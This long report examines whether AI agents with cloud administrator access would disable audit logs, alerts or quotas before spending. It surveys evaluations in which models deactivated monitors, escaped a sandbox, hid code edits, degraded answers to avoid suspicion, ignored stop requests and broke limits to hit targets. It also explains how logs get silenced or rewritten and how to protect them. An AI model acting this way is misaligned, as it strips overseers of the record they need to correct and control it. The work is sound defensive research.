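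| Kiro outage, December 2025 | Broader permissions than Amazon expected | Deleted and recreated an environment | A 13-hour outage of a cost-reporting service | Unknown | Amazon and the Financial Times, which differ on the cause | None of the three |

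## Controlled experiments and pre-release tests

Existing controlled tests each cover only part of the failure. They test what a model writes when a scenario tempts it to disable oversight, whether an agent breaks a limit to meet a target, or whether it stops when warned that its budget is nearly gone. None gives an agent administrative access to a cloud account and records whether it weakens a control before it spends.

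The rates range from under 0.01% to over 90%, largely because the researchers counted different things in different settings.

### Ability and inclination

In a test of ability, researchers tell a model to do something and see whether it can. In a test of inclination, they give it an ordinary task and see whether it does the thing unasked.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines without help, including obtaining money and computing power. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. Current models are far more capable, so these results are best read as a minimum.

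OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors on certain sabotage tasks when OpenAI pushed it to do so. In tests without such pressure, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

A single test can also show both what a model is able to do and what it does without being asked. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a restricted environment and notify a researcher. The model escaped, then published details of its method, unprompted, on several public websites.

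In oversight tests in 2024, Apollo Research gave models a goal, urged them to pursue it, and let them discover a monitor that stood in the way. OpenAI's o1 tried to deactivate the monitor in about 5% of runs. These tests were early evidence that a model might do this without a direct request, but the models are now obsolete and the instructions pushed them hard toward the goal.

An agent that can build a network can also stop an audit trail, so agents are almost certainly capable of the failure this report covers. It is still uncertain how often an agent would do this without being asked.

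### Written scenarios about disabling oversight

ESRRSim, published by Kumarage and colleagues at Amazon in April 2026, is the test that comes closest to naming this failure. It has 1,052 written scenarios in seven categories of risk. Each scenario gives a model a role and a problem, and the model replies once, in writing. The researchers tested 11 models with publicly available weights.

One category, Control Measure Subversion, has 151 scenarios in three subcategories. In the first, "oversight disabling", a model finds a monitoring or logging system and disables, corrupts or degrades it before taking a restricted action, which is almost the sequence in the airflow example. The other two cover gaining permissions the model wasn't given and working around a monitor without touching it. Kumarage and colleagues report rates only for the whole category, so the figures below include other behaviour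 as well as tampering.

| Model | All scenarios | Control Measure Subversion |
|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.7% | 18.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 32.3% | 22.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.7% | 51.0% |
| glm-4.7 | 70.5% | 56.3% |
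| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 62.3% |

The category's rates range from about 10 of the 151 scenarios for glm-5 to about 94 for Qwen3-235B. Every model except MiniMax-M2.5 did better in this category than overall.

Qwen3-235B's 62.3% rate is the share of scenarios that counted against it, which doesn't mean it would disable a log in most tasks. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, graded each reply against two weighted checklists written for that scenario, one for the visible answer and one for the reasoning behind it. A scenario counted against the model if the reply met more than 30% of the items by weight. For oversight disabling, the signs of risk include suggesting that someone switch off safety checks to make a system run better, so a model could be marked down for that advice even if it would never switch anything off itself.

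The rates also depend on the 30% cut-off. In an appendix, glm-5's overall rate is 48.2% with a cut-off of 10% and 2.9% with a cut-off of 50%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, in which only 25.8% of glm-5's replies met any item. The ranking of the models barely changes with the cut-off, so ESRRSim is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them misbehaves.

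The effectiveness of the scenarios is also in some doubt. Two human experts checked 70 of them and rated their effectiveness at 2.34 out of 3 on average, while three AI models, one of which had generated the scenarios, rated the whole set at 2.92.

The rate could be higher or lower in a live account than in a written scenario. A model responding to a written scenario can propose a drastic plan without carrying it out, so it meets no error messages or refused requests. The scenario also presents the opportunity directly, whereas an agent in a real account would have to notice that the log matters. On the other hand, a moral choice set out in 300 words is easy to recognise, while an agent halfway through a long job might change a log setting as one routine command among hundreds. The next experiment suggests that this last difference can have a large effect.

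### Breaking a limit to meet a target

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested whether agents break rules in simulated economic jobs, such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. The agents acted through software tools, so the researchers could usually check what they did rather than what they said they would do. The 828 cases included versions of the same decision in which a user asked the agent to break the rule, someone else in the simulation pressed it to, or the agent had a target to meet but nobody pushed it to break the rule.

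All eight models broke some rules, in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. Some of the rules were position limits, which cap the share of a portfolio that an agent may put into a risky asset. No model exceeded the limit when a user explicitly asked for a trade above it. When the agents had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more did so in over 30%.

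Part of this gap may come from inattention rather than willingness to break the limit, because an agent asked to break the limit is reminded that it exists, while an agent given a target for returns is not. Either way, a developer who tested only whether agents refuse improper requests would have found nothing wrong.

Ling and colleagues then ran agents for 30 rounds with a memory of earlier rounds, raising the portfolio target every ten rounds. No model broke the rules in the first ten rounds, when agents could meet the target without doing so. In the next ten, the target was impossible to meet within the rules, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. The rate stayed at zero in matched runs where the target was never raised, which is good evidence that the impossible target caused the violations.

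The airflow agent is in much the same position, because 100 processors can't finish the batch by Monday. If it acted like these agents, its behavior on easier jobs would be a poor guide to what it would do on this one.

But the same models treated different rules differently. In the wage-setting job, the final cost target of 2,200 yuan was below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. GPT-5.4 never paid less than the minimum, though it had exceeded the position limit in every round after the portfolio target became impossible. Five other models paid illegal wages in 46.7% to 100% of cases in the last ten rounds. Perhaps some models take a law that protects workers more seriously than a cap on an investment. A processor quota seems more like the investment cap than the wage law.

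These agents exceeded their limits without changing them. The simulation allowed and counted oversized trades, so an agent only had to enter a larger number. The airflow agent would need a separate step to raise its quota and another to stop the log, and could reconsider at each. The 92% and 94% figures therefore can't be used to estimate tampering.

Other experiments on budgets mostly show poor judgment about spending. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), all three models tested spent more as their budget rose, even though cheap evidence was enough to solve the 72 tasks. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had 5 million tokens to finish a job, and the test software stopped 21 runs that reached the limit. An agent that spends too much may simply not be keeping track, so an experiment on tampering needs a way to distinguish poor tracking from tampering.

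### Continuing after a request to stop

A budget warning can also make an agent hurry. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents working on software tasks, then recorded how models responded. They tested seven models at ten points in each of 150 recordings, using six wordings of the request, a total of 63,000 tests. One wording warned that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and told it to stop immediately.

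In the main experiment, agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on any set, at 11.7%.

In a smaller experiment without the signature check, agents disobeyed the budget warning more often than any other request. They disobeyed it in 20.6% of the tests on the first set of programming tasks and 31.1% on the second, or roughly 72 and 109 of 350 tests. They disobeyed a stop order that appeared to come from a human overseer in only 0.9% and 3.1% of tests. One model, Kimi K3, treated its spending limit as a deadline, responding to a budget warning by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

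Much of the disobedience probably came from doubt about who had sent the request. On the second set of tasks, the disobedience rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23.0% without the signature check and zero with it. Such doubt can be reasonable. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. An owner who wants an agent to respect budget warnings should make sure the agent can tell where the warnings came from.

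Signatures didn't prevent every failure to comply. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

ShutdownMod measures whether agents obey shutdown requests. It doesn't test tampering, because the agents had no shutdown mechanism to alter. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would get a perfect score. They suggest giving the agent access to the mechanism, as Schlatter and colleagues did in the experiment discussed earlier, where some models tampered with it to finish their task. That remains the closest experimental parallel to an agent changing a control that restricts it, though the control was an off switch and the models bought nothing.

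### Whether the model recognises the test

The newer models in ESRRSim did much better than the older ones. In the category on subverting controls, the rate fell from 56.3% for glm-4.7 to 6.6% for glm-5, and from 62.3% for Qwen3-235B to 13.9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The drop could be due to better training, or the newer models could be better at detecting that a scenario is artificial and giving the answer an evaluator would want.

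Kumarage and colleagues think both explanations fit their results. They point out that scenarios designed to probe a model's awareness of being watched produced the lowest average rate, 28.9%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 70 of them and they may have been less tempting. A more convincing test would give the same model two versions of a task that differ only in how artificial they look.

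Biyani and colleagues measured how artificial their tests looked by asking two other AI models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The two sets of programming tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request appeared. The developers' sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the models gave transcripts of genuine use. Agents obeyed more often in the developers' sessions than in one programming set and less often than in the other. The sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much recognizing a test affects obedience.

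OpenAI's card for Astra lists the model's awareness of evaluations among the limits on its alignment results. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the card's statement that if the model deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring these models and worries that Astra is already doing this on safety work it doesn't like.

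### What developers found before release

Monitoring a model while it does real work avoids some of this difficulty. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitors caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, so they resemble removing obstacles more than concealment. The monitoring found no cases of the model evading oversight.

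The rate of "fewer than 0.01%" is per completion, or single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. If a job took 200 completions and the problems were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of jobs. That estimate is probably too high, because the actual rate is below 0.01% and a few jobs may account for most of the attempts. Still, an owner who counts jobs may find the problem more common than "fewer than 0.01%" suggests.

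Anthropic found behaviour closer to tampering in earlier versions of Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, these versions took actions they weren't allowed to take and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model hid its changes from the edit history of a project's code. In another, it got an exact answer by a prohibited method and decided to make its final answer less accurate so it would look less suspicious. In both cases, the model interfered with a record after the forbidden action rather than before it, and no purchase was involved.

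The cards for other Claude models are less specific about this kind of behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on measures of risky behaviour that the model starts on its own, but was less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

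OpenAI tested Astra by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large and fairly realistic, but the ratio doesn't show how common such behaviour is, or how much of it involved logs, permissions or limits. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't show the model is reliable in every setting.

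Developers run most of these experiments and tests themselves, often using their own models as evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions, and that monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss anything the model leaves out of it. Its author claims that Anthropic states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. A finding of "no cases of evading oversight" calls for the same caution, because a monitor would miss evasion that succeeded.

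### An experiment on the full sequence

Researchers could test the whole failure by recreating the airflow firm's account in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can do no outside harm. The account would have a working audit log, budget alert and quota. The agent would receive an administrator's credential and a batch of simulations due on Monday. The sandbox could simulate the machines and the bill to avoid the cost of 5,000 real processors. It would approve every quota request, because researchers couldn't see what the agent was willing to do if it was stuck waiting for a reviewer. The agent would also need an honest alternative, such as asking an engineer who answers messages.

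The researchers would vary two things. The quota would be either large enough for the job or too small, and the agent's instructions would either leave the quota unmentioned or state that the owner had set it deliberately and didn't want it raised. This produces four conditions:

| | Quota not mentioned | Owner has forbidden an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Quota large enough | Measures how often an agent changes controls for no clear reason | Shows whether mentioning the quota changes behaviour by itself |
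| Quota too small | A raised quota may be an honest attempt to do the job | A raised quota is a knowing breach |

The main measure should be whether the agent weakened the log or the alert before it started extra machines. If that happened more often when the quota was too small, the researchers would have evidence that the agent changed the control to get the machines. Raising the quota is a poor main measure, because a sensible engineer might also raise a quota that was too small.

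Agents tend to spend more when they have more to spend, so some would probably start more machines than the job needed even with every control intact. The researchers could also use the condition with a large quota to measure that waste separately and avoid mistaking it for a result of tampering.

The owner's rule should be in the agent's original instructions, because the agent might mistake a rule that arrives mid-task as plain text for an attack, as some agents seem to have done in ShutdownMod.

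The researchers would need a second record that the agent couldn't reach. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends protecting the monitor and its records from the agent under test and any agents that help run the test, and not passing the monitor's findings back to the agent under test. It also recommends controls that stop unsafe activity without the agent's cooperation. In this experiment, the second record would capture every change to the log, alert and quota, and the sandbox would shut down if the agent tried to leave it.

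Researchers who looked only at the result would miss the failure, because an agent that stopped the log and took more processors could deliver the simulations on time, just as one that asked the engineer for them could. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for examining what an agent started with, each step it took and what it produced. The researchers should also compare the agent's final summary with the second record, to help tell whether it stopped the log to remove an obstacle or to hide what it did.

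Testers could make the test harder to recognise by inserting the blocked job into recordings of real cloud engineering work, much as Biyani and colleagues did with developers' sessions. They should also avoid mentioning a strict reviewer, given the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

With 300 runs in each condition, the experiment would take 1,200 runs per model, which is enough to detect a large difference. If the agent tampered in 15 runs with the small quota and 3 with the large one, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A smaller gap, such as 6 runs against 3, could easily be due to chance.

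### What no cases in 300 runs would mean

Suppose that an agent never tampers in 300 runs of the most tempting condition. If its true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Researchers who want 95% confidence look for the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

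*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, *p* is 0.99%. The result would make rates above about 1% implausible, but it couldn't distinguish a rate of 0.9% from zero. A firm that gave its agents 1,000 such jobs a year could still expect up to ten cases. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of runs:

| Runs without a case | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
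| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One case in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%, which is a smaller change than the headlines would suggest.

Three hundred runs may contain less information than the formula assumes. If the researchers ran ten different jobs 30 times each, and an agent always behaved the same way on a given job, they would have only ten independent observations, and the limit would be 26%. Biyani and colleagues allowed for this by grouping tests by task when they calculated their margins of error. Missed cases would also raise the limit, from 1% to about 1.2% if the scoring caught only four in five acts of tampering.

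More runs would not help if the agent behaved well because it recognised the test, or if the researchers had chosen the wrong conditions. In the first ten rounds of Ling and colleagues' portfolio test, eight models made up to 240 decisions without breaking the limit. Under the formula, their violation rate would be below about 1.2%. The target then went up, and the average violation rate over the next ten rounds was 87.5%.

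## Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Passing tests doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave a log alone, so it is safer to keep the log where the agent can't change it. The identity the agent uses, meaning the user or role the provider sees, must not be able to configure, delete or silence the record of its actions. Any one of these powers may be enough to defeat the log. An agent could set the log to record only events that read settings, delete the files already in storage, or empty the list of people who receive the alarms.

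### Separation of duties

The principle is much older than cloud computing. An employee who both pays suppliers and keeps the ledger can pay a friend and then adjust the ledger to match. Separation of duties means giving those jobs to different people, so the fraud would need both of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the same idea to computer systems. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies have to use and many companies adopt voluntarily. The current revision dates from 2020, and NIST issued a minor update in August 2025. Three of its controls matter most here:

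- AC-5, on separation of duties, says that the people who administer access should not also administer audit functions. A standard cloud administrator role combines the two.
- AU-9, on protecting audit information, covers the log's settings and the logging tools as well as the entries.
- AU-5, on logging failures, requires an alert to named people within a set time. The organisation also has to decide what else should happen, such as shutting the system down.

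The basic version of AU-9 protects the log from unauthorised changes. It does little to stop an agent with an administrator's credential, because the provider treats the agent's changes as authorised. In a stricter version, NIST tells organisations to let only some privileged users manage the log, warning that privileged users who are being audited may inhibit the audit or modify its records. The catalogue also applies least privilege to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well.

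Not every organisation has to adopt the stricter versions. According to Open Security Architecture, which republishes the catalogue, NIST selects separate storage for audit records only where a failure would have a high impact, and doesn't select hardware write-once media at any impact level.

### Building the arrangement

Suppose the airflow firm rebuilds its AWS set-up so that the agent can still create machines and networks but can't weaken the record. Google Cloud and Azure have equivalents for most parts of this set-up.

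The firm starts by creating an organisation and giving the agent its own member account. The agent can have broad rights inside that account and none outside it, so it has no access to the logs of the firm's other accounts. If no person has a credential for the agent's account, the log also shows which actions were the agent's. The agent can still stop any trail that belongs to its own account. The separation fails if someone leaves a key to another account in a file the agent can read, as happened in the Codex case.

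Next, the firm sets up a single trail from the organisation's management account. It records activity in every member account, and the agent can't stop, narrow or delete it. The trail should cover every region, including those the firm never uses. In an investigation that AWS describes, an intruder moved from one US region to another before using AI models, probably because companies often monitor their regions unevenly.

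An organisation trail doesn't protect logs that belong to individual services. When someone uses a model on Amazon Bedrock, CloudTrail records who made the request, whether it succeeded and how much text went in and out. Only a separate Bedrock log records the text itself, and an administrator of the agent's account could turn that log off.

The firm can close this gap with an organisation-level policy, which blocks listed requests from the agent's account whatever permissions the agent's role has. The list should include turning off the Bedrock log, disabling GuardDuty, and removing the account from the organisation, since neither the trail nor the policy would cover the account once it had left. The agent couldn't get around the policy by creating a more powerful role inside the account, because the policy would apply to that role too.

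If the policy blocked the agent's attempt to turn off a log, the firm would also learn of the attempt. In AWS's investigation, the log recorded both the intruder's request to create a user and AWS's refusal. But the policy blocks only the requests that somebody thought to list, and it doesn't apply to the management account.

The log files also need to be stored outside the agent's account, so the firm creates a separate log account and has the trail deliver them there. NIST's reason for separate storage is that someone who compromises the audited system shouldn't also gain control of its records. Any encryption key for the files should be kept in the log account too, because an agent that controlled the key could make the files unreadable even without access to them.

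A second account adds much less protection if the same engineer administers both, since an agent using that engineer's credentials could get into either one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence of what agents do, points out that an append-only log run within the same trust domain still requires trusting its operator. At the airflow firm, the finance manager could hold the only credential for the log account, which takes little technical skill once an engineer has set the account up.

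The administrator of the log account, or anyone who stole the administrator's credentials, could still delete the files. Write-once storage prevents this. In the strictest mode on AWS, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete a file or shorten its retention period until that period ends. AWS also has a weaker mode in which users with a special permission can lift the protection, so the firm should check which mode it has chosen. A one-year period in the strict mode would have stopped the Ubiquiti developer from cutting retention to one day.

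Write-once storage protects only the files that reach it, and it also prevents unwanted files from being deleted. If a log contains a customer's personal data, the firm may be legally required to erase data that it cannot delete. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, handles this by encrypting the sensitive content separately. It later clears that content but keeps a permanent record of each decision and its outcome.

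### Alarms for changes and for silence

The remaining risk is that someone changes the organisation trail, the policy or the storage. The firm needs an alarm for any such change, and another for refused attempts from the agent's account. Both should run in the log account and alert someone other than the agent's operator. NIST's enhanced version of AU-5 calls for alerts within seconds for the most serious failures. Alarms based on CloudTrail entries are too slow to meet that standard, but far faster than a budget alert.

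These alarms depend on log entries, so the firm also needs one that goes off when the entries stop. The simplest version sends an alert once an account has produced no entries for some time. But a quiet account may produce none all weekend, so this version would either raise false alarms or wait too long.

The firm can avoid the problem by generating its own entries. Every ten minutes, a small program makes a harmless change in the agent's account, such as updating a label on an unused resource. A second program in the log account checks that the matching entry has arrived. If no entry arrives for 30 minutes, it alerts the finance manager. At $250 an hour, the extra machines in the original example would have cost at most $125 by then.

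The test action should change something rather than only read it. If someone limited the trail to events that read settings, the test entries would disappear and the alarm would go off, whereas a test that only read a setting would keep passing. The firm should also run the test in each region. If the agent stopped the test program, the missing entries would also set off the alarm.

The silence alarm can't detect other kinds of missing entry, and it will sometimes go off because AWS is slow. The finance manager also still has to decide what to do when it goes off. NIST suggests that organisations consider a full or partial shutdown when logging fails, but accepts that many will not want to stop their main business over it. The airflow firm could reasonably compromise by leaving existing machines running but blocking new ones until somebody has checked the log.

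In the rebuilt account, the agent's attempt to stop the log on Friday evening would fail, and the finance manager would receive a message about it within minutes. However, the agent could still raise the quota and start the machines. Unless somebody acted on the message, the firm would spend $15,000 over the weekend, although it would have a good record of what happened.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

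Separate accounts keep the agent away from the record. Cryptography instead helps show that nobody has altered a record that untrusted parties have handled.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can practically find other data with the same code. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text together with the previous entry's hash. Here is a three-entry log with invented, shortened hashes:

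| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:00, agent signs in | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 21:04, agent requests 5,000 processors | 7c1e | b203 |
| 3 | 21:06, agent starts machines | b203 | 4fa9 |

Suppose someone changes 5,000 to 500 in entry 2. An investigator who recalculates the hash gets 91d6 instead of b203, which exposes the edit. If the editor also replaces b203 with 91d6, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from b203. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every later hash too.

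An administrator or anyone else who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the agent deleted the last of three entries, the other two would still form a valid chain.

The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it. If the finance manager has a note that the log had three entries and ended in 4fa9, neither a rewritten chain nor a shortened one will match. *aiAuthZ* suggests write-once storage or a public log, and other recent proposals use a blockchain. For a small firm, sending the hash each day to someone outside the engineering team would probably work as well. Each copy protects only the entries logged before it, so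 hourly copies leave up to an hour of entries exposed.

The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system that seals records of agents' runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, now uses a related design across the internet. AWS's integrity check for trails also links its records with hashes. AWS signs them with a key the customer doesn't hold, so an administrator of the customer's account could delete the log files but not forge a valid replacement.

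### Keys that protect earlier entries

Sometimes a program has to keep its log on a machine that an attacker might later take over. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect the entries written before the takeover.

The logging machine starts with a secret key, *A*₀, which a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. After adding each entry to a hash chain, the logging machine uses its current key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key. It then replaces the key with a hash of itself and permanently deletes the old one:

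*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ)

The function *H* is easy to calculate forwards and practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker who takes over after entry 2 finds only the key for entry 3 and can't calculate the earlier ones. A forged version of entry 2 would therefore carry the wrong code. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can calculate every later key and check the whole log. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who studied the same problem in 1997, named the resulting protection forward integrity.

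Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the logging machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. Cryptography also can't prevent anyone from deleting entries. It can only expose the deletion when the logging machine is next in contact with the trusted one. Preventing deletion requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to one of them for this reason.

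They also noted that their method is unnecessary if the machine has a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted one, since it can send each entry there at once. Cloud accounts usually have such a connection, so the separate log account is the better protection for the airflow firm. Forward-secure keys suit a device or server that is often offline.

The method assumes that the logging machine was trustworthy at first. But an agent with full control of the machine from the start of its job could copy *A*₀ before the first entry, and no entry from that job would be safe from it.

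The table compares these methods. A second record means one that a separate system writes about the same actions, such as the provider's bill.

| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | Forward-secure keys | Latest hash kept elsewhere | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old entry | Exposes it | Expose it if the entry predates the takeover | Exposes it if the entry predates the copy | May expose it |
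| An administrator rewrites the whole chain | Misses it | Expose changes to entries from before the takeover | Exposes changes to entries from before the copy | May expose it |
| Someone deletes the latest entries | Misses it | Expose it at the next check, for entries from before the takeover | Exposes it for entries from before the copy | Exposes it if it covers those actions |
| The agent never records an action | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Exposes it if it covers that action |
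| The agent records something false | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Exposes it if the two records conflict |

### An intact log can still be wrong

None of the cryptographic methods can reveal that an event was omitted or recorded falsely when the log was written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for agents, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

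Both problems have already occurred. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' transcripts were falsified from the start, so a hash chain would have preserved the false entries. In the Codex case, the agent's own request log was missing the calls that its separate programs made.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why stronger hashes and signatures can't reveal what an agent leaves out of its log. Over a weekend, an agent might start only the machines it should, or it might also start a forbidden machine and not log it. The log, hashes and signatures would be the same in both cases. An auditor who sees only that log can't tell which happened, and so can't honestly confirm that the agent kept to the rules.

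If a trustworthy record shows one forbidden machine, the auditor can conclude that the agent broke the rule, even if other entries are missing. Proving that the agent never broke the rule is harder, because the auditor needs a source that would have shown any violation.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call that email's status undecidable until another record shows who sent it. People would more usually assume the worst or the best, but neither assumption would be justified.

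*Hearsay*, a study by Dai and colleagues that Zhao cites, tested the difference by introducing 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. That log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result matches the theory.

The record is easier to protect in a cloud account because the provider writes the audit log. When an agent starts a machine on AWS, AWS records the request. The agent's working notes and its summary to the engineer are much easier to falsify, so an investigator should check them against the provider's log.

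The airflow firm can also use its AWS bill as a second record, which the agent can't edit. Once a month, somebody could compare the machines in the audit log with the machines on the bill. A charge with no matching log entry would suggest a gap in the log, while a logged machine with no charge might be due to a discount or a billing delay. The bill comes too late to limit the damage, and it wouldn't show free actions, such as changing somebody's permissions.

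### Who controls the top, and who reads the log

Every part of this arrangement depends on the management account. Its administrator can stop the organisation trail and remove the policy, but cannot delete files already in strict write-once storage. An agent with that administrator's credential could again turn off the logging, so the firm should never run an agent in the management account and should use the account as little as possible.

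NIST also recommends requiring two authorised people to approve moving or deleting audit information, and suggests rotating the people so that no pair gets used to cooperating. At the airflow firm, the engineer could know the management account's password while the finance manager holds the device that generates its login codes. This is inconvenient, but the firm should rarely need to log in.

Even a well-protected log is useless if nobody reads it. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to review its records, and a busy firm can easily end up with a review policy that nobody follows. Another AI model could do most of the reading. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a system in which simple rules flag suspicious actions and a model examines only the flagged ones before they run.

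A test of this approach used 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of which were unsafe. When the model examined every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When rules chose which actions it examined, it caught 72.8%, wrongly flagged 5.9%, and used 69% fewer tokens. Even a complete and authentic log can be too vague to be useful, and some of the misses came from vague records. For example, the benchmark identified clicks by the number of an item on the page and not by its label, so the rules couldn't tell which button the agent had pressed.

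Zhang and colleagues excluded tampering from their study. They stored the logs in an isolated environment that the agents couldn't access, and assumed that nobody could alter or delete them. That is a reasonable way to study detection, but their results apply only to owners who have already built something like the arrangement above. A monitor that reads a log the agent controls could do much worse.

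False alarms are likely to be the bigger problem in practice. Suppose one job in 1,000 is unsafe. At the study's rates, the cheaper system would have a 73% chance of catching it and would also flag about 59 safe jobs. If each false alarm took 15 minutes to check, a reviewer would spend nearly 15 hours on them and might well stop reading carefully before finding the unsafe job. Alarms for blocked attempts to stop the log should be far rarer and more informative, so it makes sense for a person to check those first.

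### When an agent needs to change the log

The main objection to keeping logging out of an agent's reach is that an agent that builds infrastructure may have a good reason to change it. The agent might be adding a service that needs a log, moving an account between regions, or fixing a setting that fills the storage with useless entries. If every such change has to wait for a person, the firm loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

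Much of this work doesn't involve the protected record. Engineers spend more time on application logs, which record errors and performance, than on the audit log. The agent can have full control of application logs in its own account. It could also be allowed to create additional audit logs, as long as it can send them only to destinations the firm owns. Without that restriction, a misled agent could send an outsider a record of everything that happens in the account.

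Someone who isn't responsible for the agent's task should approve or reject any change to the protected record. The agent writes the proposed change and the reason for it. If the change is approved, a deployment program applies it using a credential that the agent doesn't hold. This way the agent can still find the fault and draft the correction.

The approval has to cover the exact change. In Zhao's example, a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window before an email goes out, and the agent records the click. That record shows that somebody clicked, but not what they approved. A better system records the approval outside the agent's control, along with the recipient and a hash of the attachment, so the agent can't swap in a different file afterwards. For a logging change, the record should include the old and new settings.

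The separate party should usually be a person, because a second agent may share the first one's assumptions. But people sometimes approve requests without reading them, especially when there are many. Zhao suggests letting a person approve a clearly defined batch at once, which reduces the number of decisions and still lets them be checked later.

The staff time needed depends mostly on the number of changes to review. If the airflow firm's agent proposed five a week and each took ten minutes to review, the firm would spend 50 minutes a week on them. Delay is a bigger concern at night and on weekends, but an agent seldom needs a change to the audit log to meet its deadline. A company with hundreds of agents would need a rota of reviewers and probably want to pre-approve the most common changes.

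A company with only one engineer can't separate duties within its technical staff. It could give the log account to its accountant or an outside contractor, but that costs money and means trusting another person. Even so, setting up write-once log storage and an alarm that reaches a second person would take an engineer perhaps a day or two, which seems worthwhile for any firm that gives an agent administrative access.

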